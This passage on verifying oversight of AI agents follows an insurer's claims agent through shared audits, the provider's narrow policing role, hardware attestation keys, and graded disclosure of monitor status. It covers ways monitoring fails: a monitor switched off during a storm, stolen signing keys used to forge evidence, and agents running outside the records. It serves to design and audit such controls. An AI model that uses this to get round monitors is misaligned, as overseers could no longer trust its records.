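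Audits cost small companies proportionately more. Suppose a competent review of a monitor costs 20,000 dollars. A large insurer could afford that, but a broker with six employees might give up its agent or hide it. If the broker and 399 other firms use the same standard configuration from a provider, they can share one review for 50 dollars each, and an automatic check can confirm that each firm is running the reviewed version. Sharing reviews would push small companies towards the largest providers, though, and an error in the review would affect all 400 firms. Regulators could also exempt agents that can do little harm, but they should not base the exemption on the number of employees, because a tiny company's agent can decide thousands of claims.

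Few companies want their AI provider to police them. The provider might need to see confidential data, and it could use a safety rule as a pretext to punish a customer who was about to leave. It could also be overcautious and shut down an insurer's claims agent on the night of a storm, when families most need their money. These are good reasons to give the provider a narrow role. It could confirm that the agreed safeguards are running, without reading any claims, and let an auditor or regulator decide what to do if they are not. The contract could allow the provider to stop the agent immediately in a few defined emergencies, such as when a thief has taken control of the agent.

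Verifiers will find it harder to avoid relying on a few hardware makers, whose signing keys someone might steal. A second maker helps only if the verifier requires a statement from both. Suppose each maker has a 2% chance of losing control of a key in a given year, independently of the other. The chance that someone can forge the required evidence is then about 4% if the verifier accepts either maker's statement and 0.04% if it requires both. Most insurers would not want to pay for two sets of hardware, so a verifier should also use evidence that does not come from the hardware, such as the bank's list of payments and reports from employees.

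### What the insurer could show to each party

The insurer can make its deployment verifiable through graded disclosure, which means giving each party only the detail it needs. Publishing the full configuration would help fraudsters, who would learn which claims the agent pays without human approval.

| Who | What the insurer could show | What that would establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
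| Policyholder | A signed yes-or-no statement with each decision | Whether the approved safeguards were on for that decision | Whether they work well |
| Public | Quarterly figures for decisions made with a safeguard off, and the auditor's name | Whether oversight is getting better or worse | Whether the figures are right, unless the auditor confirms them |
| Large customer | The public figures for its own members, and notice of important changes | Whether the insurer is keeping to the contract | The exact settings |
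| Provider | The version and settings of the provider's own product | Whether the insurer has altered it | What the insurer's other systems do |
| Outside auditor | The full configuration, its history and a random sample of sessions | Whether the safeguards were on and how well they worked | Whether another agent ran outside the records |
| Internal audit and regulator | Everything the auditor sees, plus the names of staff | Who made or ordered a change | Also whether another agent ran outside the records |

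Suppose the administrator switches the monitor off for six hours on the night of the storm, and the agent decides 700 claims in that time. None of those policyholders would receive a valid "yes". Many would not notice it was missing, so the insurer's policy documents should tell customers to expect a statement, and the auditor could run a website that checks it.

The public figures would depend on what the insurer counts. The monitor was on for 99.7% of the 91-day quarter, but if the agent decided 10,000 claims in that time, it decided 7% of them without a monitor. The insurer should therefore publish the share of decisions that were monitored, because a monitor may be off when the agent is busiest.

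The auditor would see the change in the configuration's history and could check a sample of the 700 decisions for wrongful refusals. The auditor would not need the administrator's name for this, but the regulator might, because it may have to establish whether the administrator acted alone or on the director's orders.

A "yes" is useful to a policyholder only if someone other than the insurer decides what counts as an approved configuration. The auditor could publish the hash of each configuration it has approved, and the website could compare that hash with the one in the policyholder's statement. The auditor could also approve a range of settings, such as any payment limit up to 500 dollars, to avoid a new review for every small change. The insurer could then lower the limit freely but would need the auditor's agreement to raise it above 500 dollars.
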